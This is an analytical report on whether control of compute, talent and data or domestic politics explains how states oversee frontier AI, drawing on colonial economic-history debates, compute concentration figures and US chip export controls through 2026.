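# Who governs frontier AI: how much is decided by compute and talent, and how much by politics

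## The question and the two explanations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Most of these companies are American and nearly all the rest are Chinese. Since 2023 governments have tried very different ways of overseeing them, from binding statutes to voluntary agreements. Which countries have the technology does not fully explain these differences.

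The European Union and the United States show the difficulty. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, but its governments and industries depend on models that others make. The United States has the companies, but it had no comparable federal statute in June 2026, when an export-control order led one of them, Anthropic, to switch off two of its models worldwide. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the shock in Europe, where a French government council saw the "kill switch" it had long feared. Washington had been home to the companies for years without using that power, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Resources made the order possible, but they do not obviously explain why Washington issued it when it did or why it lifted the restrictions.

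### The inputs and the institutions

Frontier AI depends mainly on compute, talent and data. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. Engineers measure the amount of computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Talent is the researchers and engineers able to build, test or inspect models. Data is the material that models learn from, such as text, code and images. A state's or company's resource endowment is the compute, talent and data it has at a given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also counts algorithms as an input and treats skilled people as the source of all the others. Algorithms, data and trained models are easy to copy but chips are not, and much of the argument over who governs AI starts from that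 difference.

An oversight institution is a standing arrangement that settles who writes the rules for frontier AI, who may inspect it and who may stop it. Rules can come from a legislature, an agency, a standards body or the company itself. A right to inspect is of little use without the means to do so. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their own models. The power to stop a release may lie with a ministry, a court or only the developer. It can also be hard to tell whether a duty is binding or just a request. Fried writes that Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 requires American companies to give the federal government access to new models before release, but the order itself refers to a voluntary framework.

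Compute and talent may matter more for some of these features than for others. To write a binding law, a state needs a parliament and a market that companies want to sell in. Inspection takes talent. A government can stop a model everywhere only if it has legal reach over the company or the machines that run it. Compute could therefore determine who can stop a model but have little effect on who writes the rules.

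### The two explanations at their strongest

The resource explanation is that the distribution of compute, talent and data determines which oversight institutions are adopted. Its strongest support is the physical nature of compute. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. The owner of the chips can exclude others from using them, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. A few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that fabrication requires. Sastry and colleagues infer that compute lets policymakers see what developers are doing, steer which systems get built, and enforce rules.

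This explanation also covers why some states govern frontier AI and others do not. A government with no large data centres on its soil and no developers under its law has little to inspect and nothing to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a prediction that countries in the "Compute South", whose data centres hold less advanced chips, are in a weaker position to shape how AI develops, and that those in the "Compute Desert", which have no such data centres, have few prospects of using compute to influence it at all. A similar argument applies inside a country. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisations that control compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. A ministry that has to ask a company what its model can do will tend to write rules the company finds acceptable. On this view, it hardly matters which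 party is in office, because every party faces the same pattern of ownership and ends up with much the same institutions.

Sastry and colleagues do not go that far themselves. They call the governance of compute "not the whole story" of AI governance.

The political explanation gives resources a smaller part. They set wide limits, within which party competition, elite interests and bargaining settle the outcome. Its best argument is that a government can have leverage without using it. A government with every leading company on its territory can license them, subsidise them, buy from them or leave them alone. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) accepts that companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise on which effective governance depends, while states keep formidable powers to coerce and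 regulate. But he argues that neither side may have much incentive to use its power towards a common end, which supports the political explanation because incentives are part of politics.

Defenders of the political explanation can add that a country's endowment of compute and talent is itself partly a product of policy, since governments subsidise chip production and restrict chip exports. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who see technology as a political choice, and argues that AI will by default concentrate power unless institutions force it onto another path. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists compute, talent and the political environment among the conditions that differ between countries, and says that none of them determines the quality of regulation. Since two countries could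 adopt the same institution and run it well or badly, this claim leaves open whether those conditions determine which institutions a country adopts.

The political explanation has its own weakness. It fits almost any outcome, because whoever made a decision always had interests. Unless its defenders say in advance when institutions should change and in which direction, no case can count against it.

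Both explanations concern who does govern frontier AI, not who ought to. In a May 2026 encyclical that Fried quotes, Pope Leo XIV addressed who ought to govern, rejecting "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern."

### What "determine" can mean

People who say that resources determine oversight may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

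The claim may be that a state needs compute and talent to have institutions that govern frontier AI. The AI Act is a clear counterexample for binding rules. The claim looks much stronger for the power to switch a model off worldwide, because the order of June 2026 worked on a company subject to American law.

They may mean that resources are sufficient, so that every state with them gets the institution. This claim is bold and easy to refute, because it fails if one state changes its institutions while keeping its resources, or if two states with similar resources adopt different institutions.

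Or they may mean that differences in resources cause most of the variation in oversight across countries and years. The answer then depends on which countries and years are compared. Across the whole world, resources range from enormous to nothing, so they could account for a good deal of the variation. The United States' share of the world's frontier resources moved little from 2023 to 2026, so resources could account for almost none of the changes in oversight there, even if their effect is just as strong. A scholar who compares countries and one who studies US policy over time can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

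### An older dispute over endowments

Since the 1990s, economic historians have had a similar argument about why Canada and the United States grew rich while most of the rest of the Americas, which had long been richer, did not. In a series of papers that began in 1997, Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argued that the difference began with the conditions colonists found. Where soil and climate suited sugar, planters bought slaves and a small elite came to own nearly everything. In much of Spanish America, large native populations survived, and the Crown granted rights over land, labour and minerals to a few. Both cases led to extreme inequality, and the resulting elites limited voting, taxation and public schooling.

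Their evidence was mostly historical comparison between North America and the rest of the Americas. Nunn (2007), in *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas*, tested the argument statistically on 29 countries. In the raw data, the share of the population in slavery in 1750 is only weakly related to income in 2000. The relation is strong once Nunn controls for the colonising power and for population density in 1750. Slaves made up 90 percent of Jamaica's population and 46 percent of the Bahamas'. Nunn estimates that with the Bahamas' share, Jamaica's income per head would have been $11,580 instead of $3,640. The relation is weaker but still holds when he excludes Canada and the United States.

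The evidence for the middle of the chain was weaker. In 12 former British colonies in and around the Caribbean, Nunn found that slavery on large plantations did no more damage than other kinds, and perhaps less. Within the United States, slavery in 1860 was associated with unequal landholding, but unequal landholding did not predict later poverty. The evidence therefore supports a link between the two ends of the argument, but not the mechanism that is supposed to join them. Similarly, if states rich in compute turn out to share some form of AI oversight, that alone would not show how the one led to the other.

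Acemoglu, Bautista and colleagues (2007), in *Economic and Political Inequality in Development*, measured the two kinds of inequality separately in the Colombian state of Cundinamarca. They used land censuses of 1879 and 1890 for economic inequality, and lists of mayors between 1875 and 1895 for political inequality, since the lists show where a few people held on to the office. Municipalities where landholding was more unequal are better off today, with more children in school and less poverty, while those where a few people monopolised the mayoralty are worse off. They favour the explanation that rich landowners kept grasping politicians in check. The evidence comes from one state and the correlation does not prove a cause, but it does show that concentrated wealth and concentrated office do not always occur together and can even be associated with opposite outcomes. Inferring that a few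 companies hold the power because they own the compute assumes that the two go together.

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) is the best-known challenge to explanations from endowment. It estimates how prosperous former European colonies were in 1500 from the share of people living in towns (41 countries) and from population density (91 countries). The colonies that were richer then are poorer now. An urban share ten percentage points higher in 1500 went with, on average, less than half the income per head in 1995. Among countries that Europe never colonised, including those in Europe, the places that were richer in 1500 are still richer. Climate and soil changed little over those five centuries, so if they directly affected income, the rich colonies should have stayed rich.

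Acemoglu and his co-authors trace the reversal to colonial institutions. In places with many people to tax or force into mines, Europeans built or took over extractive institutions, which gave power to a few and left everyone else's property open to seizure. They settled in large numbers in sparsely populated places, where they demanded secure property rights for themselves. The difference began to matter when industry arrived. In 1750 India produced more industrial goods per head than the future United States, but a century later India had fallen far behind.

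This work helped win its three authors the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and critics have gone at it from several sides:

- *The measures of wealth in 1500.* *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) reports that a fuller set of urbanisation figures gives a slightly positive relation, too weak to distinguish from none, and that the density figures mismeasure arable land.
- *Places or people.* Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, confirm the reversal for territories but find that prosperity persisted among peoples and their descendants, wherever they moved. They think skills matter more than institutions. In the vocabulary of AI, that is a vote for talent.
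- *Settlers' connections.* Reddy (2025), in *Why Nobelists Fail*, argues that settlers' privileged ties to their home countries could explain the divergence just as well.

A 2001 companion paper by the same three economists has been more disputed. It used death rates among early European settlers to isolate the effect of institutions on income. The economist David Albouy objected that the paper had death rates for only 28 of its 64 countries and took the other 36 from places with supposedly similar diseases. The three economists replied that his result depended heavily on one outlier, Gambia. *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 352 experts in which 51 percent leaned towards Albouy and 38 percent towards the original paper, though nearly all agreed that institutions matter for development.

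The claim that institutions matter more than endowments is about what makes countries rich. For AI, the most useful part of the dispute is the earlier question of why a state adopts one institution rather than another, which both camps tend to pass over. Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of Engerman and Sokoloff's answer to that question. They agree that population density, disease and land fit for sugar shaped what the colonisers chose to build. Their example is a Spanish expedition that founded Buenos Aires in 1536, could not enslave enough people to feed itself, and retreated upriver to Asunción, where the population was denser and it set up forced labour. The expedition had the same men and the same aims in both places, but it built a different society in Asunción because the endowment was different.

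Their own tables allow a rough estimate of how far this goes. Population density in 1500, taken alone, accounts for about 16 percent of the differences in how well 75 former colonies protected property from seizure in 1985–1995, and for about 12 percent of the differences in limits on executive power across 84 former colonies in 1990. Population figures from five centuries ago contain large errors, which lower these percentages. Even so, the endowment had a clear effect on institutions but left most of the variation unexplained. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, Johnson (2025) gives a starker example by comparing the two Koreas, which were one people on one peninsula until 1945 and then had institutions about as different as any in the world.

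### Constant causes and changing rules

*Reversal of Fortune* also offers a piece of reasoning that carries over to AI almost unaltered. Suppose one could score the strictness of oversight in country *i* in year *t* and call it O. Let R be the country's share of frontier resources, which hardly moves over a few years, P the politics of the moment, K the capability of the best models anywhere, and u everything else. Then, much as Acemoglu and colleagues write it for geography and technology:

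Oᵢₜ = a + b·Rᵢ + c·Kₜ + d·Kₜ·Rᵢ + e·Pᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

Subtract one year from the next, and whatever stayed the same drops out:

ΔOᵢ = (c + d·Rᵢ)·ΔK + e·ΔPᵢ + Δuᵢ

The term b·Rᵢ has dropped out. Even if b is large and resources explain well why the United States differs from Uruguay, a constant share cannot by itself explain why American oversight in 2026 differs from American oversight in 2024. Oversight does change quickly. Chesterman recalls that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England launched AI safety institutes on several continents. Two years later, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Most of the leading companies were American in both 2023 and 2025.

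A change has to be explained by something that also changed, and both politics and capability are candidates. Models can do far more each year, some of it dangerous, and governments may be reacting to that, whoever leads them. Chesterman holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as creating the United Nations required a world war. Resources could still play a part through the term d·Kₜ·Rᵢ, since a jump in capability may matter most to the states that host the models and are therefore in a position to act. Capability also depends on resources in another way, because more compute makes models more capable, so growth in the world's total compute drives K. If capability turned out to be the main cause, this would partly support the resource explanation. But that explanation is about how compute is distributed, and the total can grow tenfold while every country's share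 stays the same.

| | Resource explanation | Political explanation | Growing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time within one country | Oversight holds steady while the country's share of compute and talent does | Oversight shifts with elections, coalitions and lobbying, even if the share is flat | Oversight tightens after jumps in what models can do |
| Across countries with similar resources | Similar institutions | Different institutions, in line with each country's parties and ruling groups | Moves in the same direction at about the same time |
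| When power changes hands | New names, much the same substance | Real change in who writes, inspects or stops, or in whether duties bind | A new government soon returns to its predecessor's course |

Acemoglu and colleagues used timing to separate rival causes. European farming methods reached the colonies between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, but the reversal came later, with industry, so they ruled out the methods as its cause. The equivalent test for AI is whether rules change after elections or after new models. Washington's change of policy in 2026 shows how hard that can be to determine. In April Anthropic restricted access to a model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit flaws in software, and by the middle of the year, Chesterman notes, worries about cybersecurity were beginning to change Washington's thinking. The president and, broadly, the country's share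 of compute were the same as in 2025, which suggests that the new capabilities caused the change. But the administration had also quarreled bitterly with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of its models, so politics could also explain an order imposed on the company in June.

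## How concentrated compute, talent and data are, and what part politics played

The resource explanation starts from how unevenly compute is distributed. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing data collection by the research group Epoch AI. They are based mainly on customs records, which can place a chip in the wrong country. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

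According to an older Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as a minimum because they include only verified systems.

### Who owns the chips

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These five are the American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI calculates that Google alone owned about 25 percent, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

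The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same holdings by electrical power and gets about 11 percent for China, presumably because Chinese companies' chips perform fewer operations per watt.

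The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts it as belonging to the cloud companies that rent it to them, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and recommendation systems, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many clusters from another country, so a cluster's location does not show who uses it either.

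### A concentration index

Antitrust authorities summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each holder's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and *n* holders with equal shares score 10,000/*n*. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

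For countries, the index is between 5,284 and 5,608, which indicates more concentration than an even split between two countries (5,000). The two known shares contribute 72² + 10² = 5,284. The other 18 percent adds almost nothing if many countries split it, and 18² = 324 if one country has it all.

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of compute. Google had around 5 million (25 percent), Microsoft 3.5 million (17.5 percent), Amazon 2.5 million (12.5 percent), Meta 2.25 million (11.25 percent) and Oracle 1 million (5 percent). The squares of these shares add up to 625 + 306 + 156 + 127 + 25 = 1,239. If none of the remaining owners is bigger than Oracle, they add at most about 140. By the antitrust standard this is only moderate concentration, equivalent to seven or eight firms of equal size. But all five companies are under the US government's jurisdiction, and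 if they are counted as a single owner, they alone contribute 71² = 5,041.

The supply chain is much more concentrated further up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

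| What is divided up | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by country | United States 72%, China about 10% | 5,284 to 5,608 |
| AI compute owned at the end of 2025, by company | Google 25%, Microsoft 17.5%, Amazon 12.5% | about 1,240 to 1,380 |
| AI compute, by designer of the chips | Nvidia over 60% | above 3,600 |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC, almost all | close to 10,000 |
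| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, all | 10,000 |

Each of the last three rows is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Two of the three are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have no leading frontier AI companies. Washington can still use them to cut others off, because American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The index measures shares and does not include this legal reach.

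### Talent and data

Researchers are spread more widely than chips. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 42 percent of them worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, compared with 59 and 11 percent in 2019. The two 2022 shares contribute 42² + 28² = 2,548 to an index of concentration, less than half the figure for compute.

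But 47 percent of the researchers in the same 2022 group took their first degrees in China and only 18 percent in the United States, so much of America's talent came from abroad. These numbers are old, and conference papers are a poor record of researchers at frontier companies, which publish less of their best work than universities do.

Data is the hardest input to measure. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and several can hold the same text at once, so shares are less meaningful than they are for chips. The infrastructure where governments and businesses keep their own data is easier to locate. The United States accounts for an estimated 87 percent of global cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank, and under the US Cloud Act of 2018 American investigators can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. This shows legal reach over other people's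 data, but is weak evidence of who has the best training data.

### The census of cloud regions

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) studied where in the world developers could rent AI chips. They examined the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, and interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that customers select by location, and noted whether each region offered any of five Nvidia chips. The most relevant of these were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100, the newest at the time.

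A count in October 2023 found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 of those and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on V100s.

Lehdonvirta and his co-authors coined the terms Compute South and Compute Desert for two of their three classes of country:

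- *Compute North*: the United States, China and 15 others with A100s or H100s, chips suitable for training advanced models. All but India of those 15 are in the Global North.
- *Compute South*: 13 countries with only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. All but Switzerland are in the Global South.
- *Compute Desert*: every other country, including some rich states as well as nearly all poor ones.

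The method shows which chips a region has but not how many, a limit that the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the same method, also acknowledges. China had the most regions, but the United States has about seven times as much compute. The census also left out Google's own chips, which now make up most of the world's largest company holding of compute, and private clusters such as Meta's. It is best read as a map of which governments have at least some chips under their jurisdiction.

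*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, examines who controls the machines. It distinguishes between the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of its owner and the nationality of its chip supplier. The researchers added three European providers and found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The EU had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

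American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The EU has the most regions on its territory, but its companies own almost none. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres that were both on their soil and run by their own firms, although the count excluded smaller local providers. Nvidia supplied most of the chips, regardless of who owned the data centre.

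The best hardware was in the United States, and much of this pattern may have arisen without any government intending it. Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Chile and South Africa had only V100s. The interviewees gave two commercial reasons. New chips may reach the home market first, and customers can train models on distant hardware, so providers put their largest clusters where the first big customers were and let the others connect from abroad. Running a finished model is more sensitive to distance, so older chips are spread more evenly.

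### American chip controls since 2022

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons without a licence. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed such controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall just below the limits. In October 2023 the department switched to a test based on performance density and extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop China buying through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

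In its last days, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious measure, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set out in law how compute could be distributed geographically. The rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, exempted 18 allies, and capped how many chips most other countries could buy. Large cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation, but they then had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

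The Trump administration changed direction several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, without a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences. Mackenzie Hawkins's *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip" in talks over Chinese rare-earth minerals. Washington was to receive 15 percent of the H20 revenue, but Beijing then refused the chips. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent fee. Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii* connects this decision to the close relationship that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built with the president.

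Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200-class chips that exporters had asked to sell to Chinese companies, according to a congressional disclosure covered in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the congressional committee in July that there had been very few shipments, and Nvidia has since stopped them.

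Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the administration restricted this too. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, about 760 H100s' worth. This limit applies to rented capacity, whereas the compute thresholds in some AI laws apply to the training of a single model. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

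The Commerce Department once advised that export law did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department had even backed a bill to give it that authority. The department now holds that such rentals to Chinese firms have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its announcement describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission that the agencies disagreed.

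Enforcement is uncertain. A week after the rule appeared, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump. Huang had resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation over its chip dealings. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* doubts that Commerce will now enforce the rule. But in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg says he expects Congress to push for tighter controls. Three bills to tighten them are pending.

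Bargaining and access to the president explain the reversals better than the American lead in compute, which held throughout these four years. But Washington could restrict these chips only because so few companies make them. China's position in rare earths gave Beijing similar leverage.

### What the controls did to China

Nobody outside China knows with any precision how many AI chips it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two separate estimates from April 2026, one adding up chips from every source and the other working back from what Chinese models need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk is confident of that number only to within an order of magnitude. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays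 a projection that about 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

Licence applications roughly indicate how much computing power the controls held back. An H200 can do about as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the 3.4 million chips sought in six months would have more than doubled the stock that ChinaTalk estimated in April. Companies may have asked for more than they needed because they expected refusals, but even half that number would have changed China's position considerably.

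Despite the controls, China gained compute through smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its central figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about another fifth by November 2026, and about a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. Almost all the foreign capacity that Epoch has traced to likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia. American policy therefore moved compute into a country that had only one AI-capable cloud region in 2023, equipped with V100s.

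The November rule's effect will depend on how many rentals it stops. ChinaTalk's model implies that each additional 10 percentage points of rentals stopped would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The model covers only compute. An exemption for commercial recommendation systems could weaken the rule, because the largest Johor operator earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's parent.

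Inside China, the controls created room for domestic suppliers. Huang said Nvidia's share of the market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent by May 2025, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He called the controls a failure because they had spurred Beijing to invest in its own supply chain, though Nvidia also had billions of dollars at stake. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

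China's share of compute is also low partly because its government has chosen to accept less compute now for the sake of independence later. Beijing discouraged purchases of American chips to help domestic makers, but granted exceptions to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Officials also considered tying H200 imports to purchases of Chinese chips.

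The effect on models is smaller than the effect on chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an Institute for Progress analysis in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, the US government has far more control over where chips go than over who can build capable models.

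### Subsidies, visas, land and other levers

Export controls are the clearest case of politics shaping resources, but governments also pay for resources. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion to bring chip factories to the US. This funding addresses the country's weakness in fabrication but cannot explain its lead in data centres, for which private money is far more important. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five hyperscalers would spend roughly $764 billion in 2026 alone.

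Publicly owned compute is small by comparison. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 AI chips. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues described it in 2024 as a possible alternative to commercial clouds, Meta was already investing in 340,000 chips. Many national projects also run on hyperscalers' infrastructure. Government purchasing rules may do more to shift ownership. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty and aims to keep foreign providers out of sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

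Visa rules affect talent in the same way. Nearly half of leading researchers took their first degree in China, so the share working in the United States depends on who may enter and stay. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. The following month China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers. MacroPolo's figures stop in 2022, so they don't cover either change.

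Gulf governments offered money and energy, and the US government decided whether they got chips. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in the 2023 census, none with AI chips. In May 2025, the UAE and the Trump administration announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

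In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. These controls would restrict know-how and finished models, where China is strong, whereas the American ones mainly restrict hardware.

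Compute can also depend on residents and town officials who have no role in AI policy. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks disputes over data centres, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025. Data centres use local land, water and electricity, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Not all of that capacity was lost, since some projects were only delayed and a developer blocked in one county may build in another.

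### Why the direction of cause matters

If politics helps decide who has compute, then comparing countries' compute with their rules can mislead. Let O again be the strictness of a country's oversight, R its resources and P its politics, here the strength of a coalition that wants a large AI industry. Suppose that

O = b·R + e·P + u

R = g·P + v

where u and v stand for everything else and are unrelated to P and to each other. The true effect of resources on oversight is b. A researcher who compares O with R and ignores P will instead find, on average,

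b + e·g·Var(P) / Var(R)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something differs between countries. The second term is the error. Suppose the coalition builds compute (g = 1) and resists strict rules (e = −1), resources have no effect at all (b = 0), and P and v each have a variance of 1. Then Var(R) = 2, and the comparison gives −0.5. Compute would seem to weaken oversight when the coalition was responsible for both.

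The error exaggerates the role of resources when politics and resources affect oversight in the same direction, but it can also hide that role. For example, if a government wants domestic data centres so that it can enforce strict rules on them, g and e are both positive, which would hide any tendency of compute to weaken regulation.

The error is larger when more of the difference in resources is political. If v has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the false effect in the example shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1. The gap between the United States and Chile in 2023 probably came in large part from early customers and economies of scale. US policy contributed much more to the gap between American and Chinese clouds, so a correlation based on that pair is less reliable.

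Oversight can also change the distribution of resources directly. Chip controls are rules about who may build frontier AI, and the November 2026 rule also requires data centres to identify their customers. It is partly circular to count such controls as American oversight and then explain them by America's large share of compute, because they help maintain that share.

Even so, b may not be zero, because politics may create an industry that later becomes powerful enough to shape the rules. Resources then have a real effect even though politics came first. To separate the effect of resources from that of politics, a researcher needs a country whose resources changed because of decisions made elsewhere. China after the American chip controls of October 2022 is one candidate, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, so any change in Chinese rules could equally be a response to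 new capabilities. Malaysia may be a better case. Its government welcomed data centres, but much of the demand in Johor came from American limits on sales to China. If hosting compute gives a state more say over frontier AI, Malaysia should have gained some.

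## What power hosting compute gives a state

The data centres in Johor stand on Malaysian land, use Malaysian electricity and are subject to Malaysian courts. The government knows about them because nobody can build one without permits and a grid connection. It can tax them and attach conditions to their permits, such as keeping records of who rents the chips. It can enforce an order by sending in officials or cutting off the power.

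### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues attribute the usefulness of compute to regulators to four properties, and each permits something different.

A government can detect a large computing cluster from building permits, grid connections or satellite images. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, would draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. But to learn which customer is training what, officials need the operator's records, and asking for them raises privacy concerns because most data centres also host ordinary business.

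Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. A government with authority over the holder can therefore steer compute towards some projects, or cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Ideas are much harder to withhold. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

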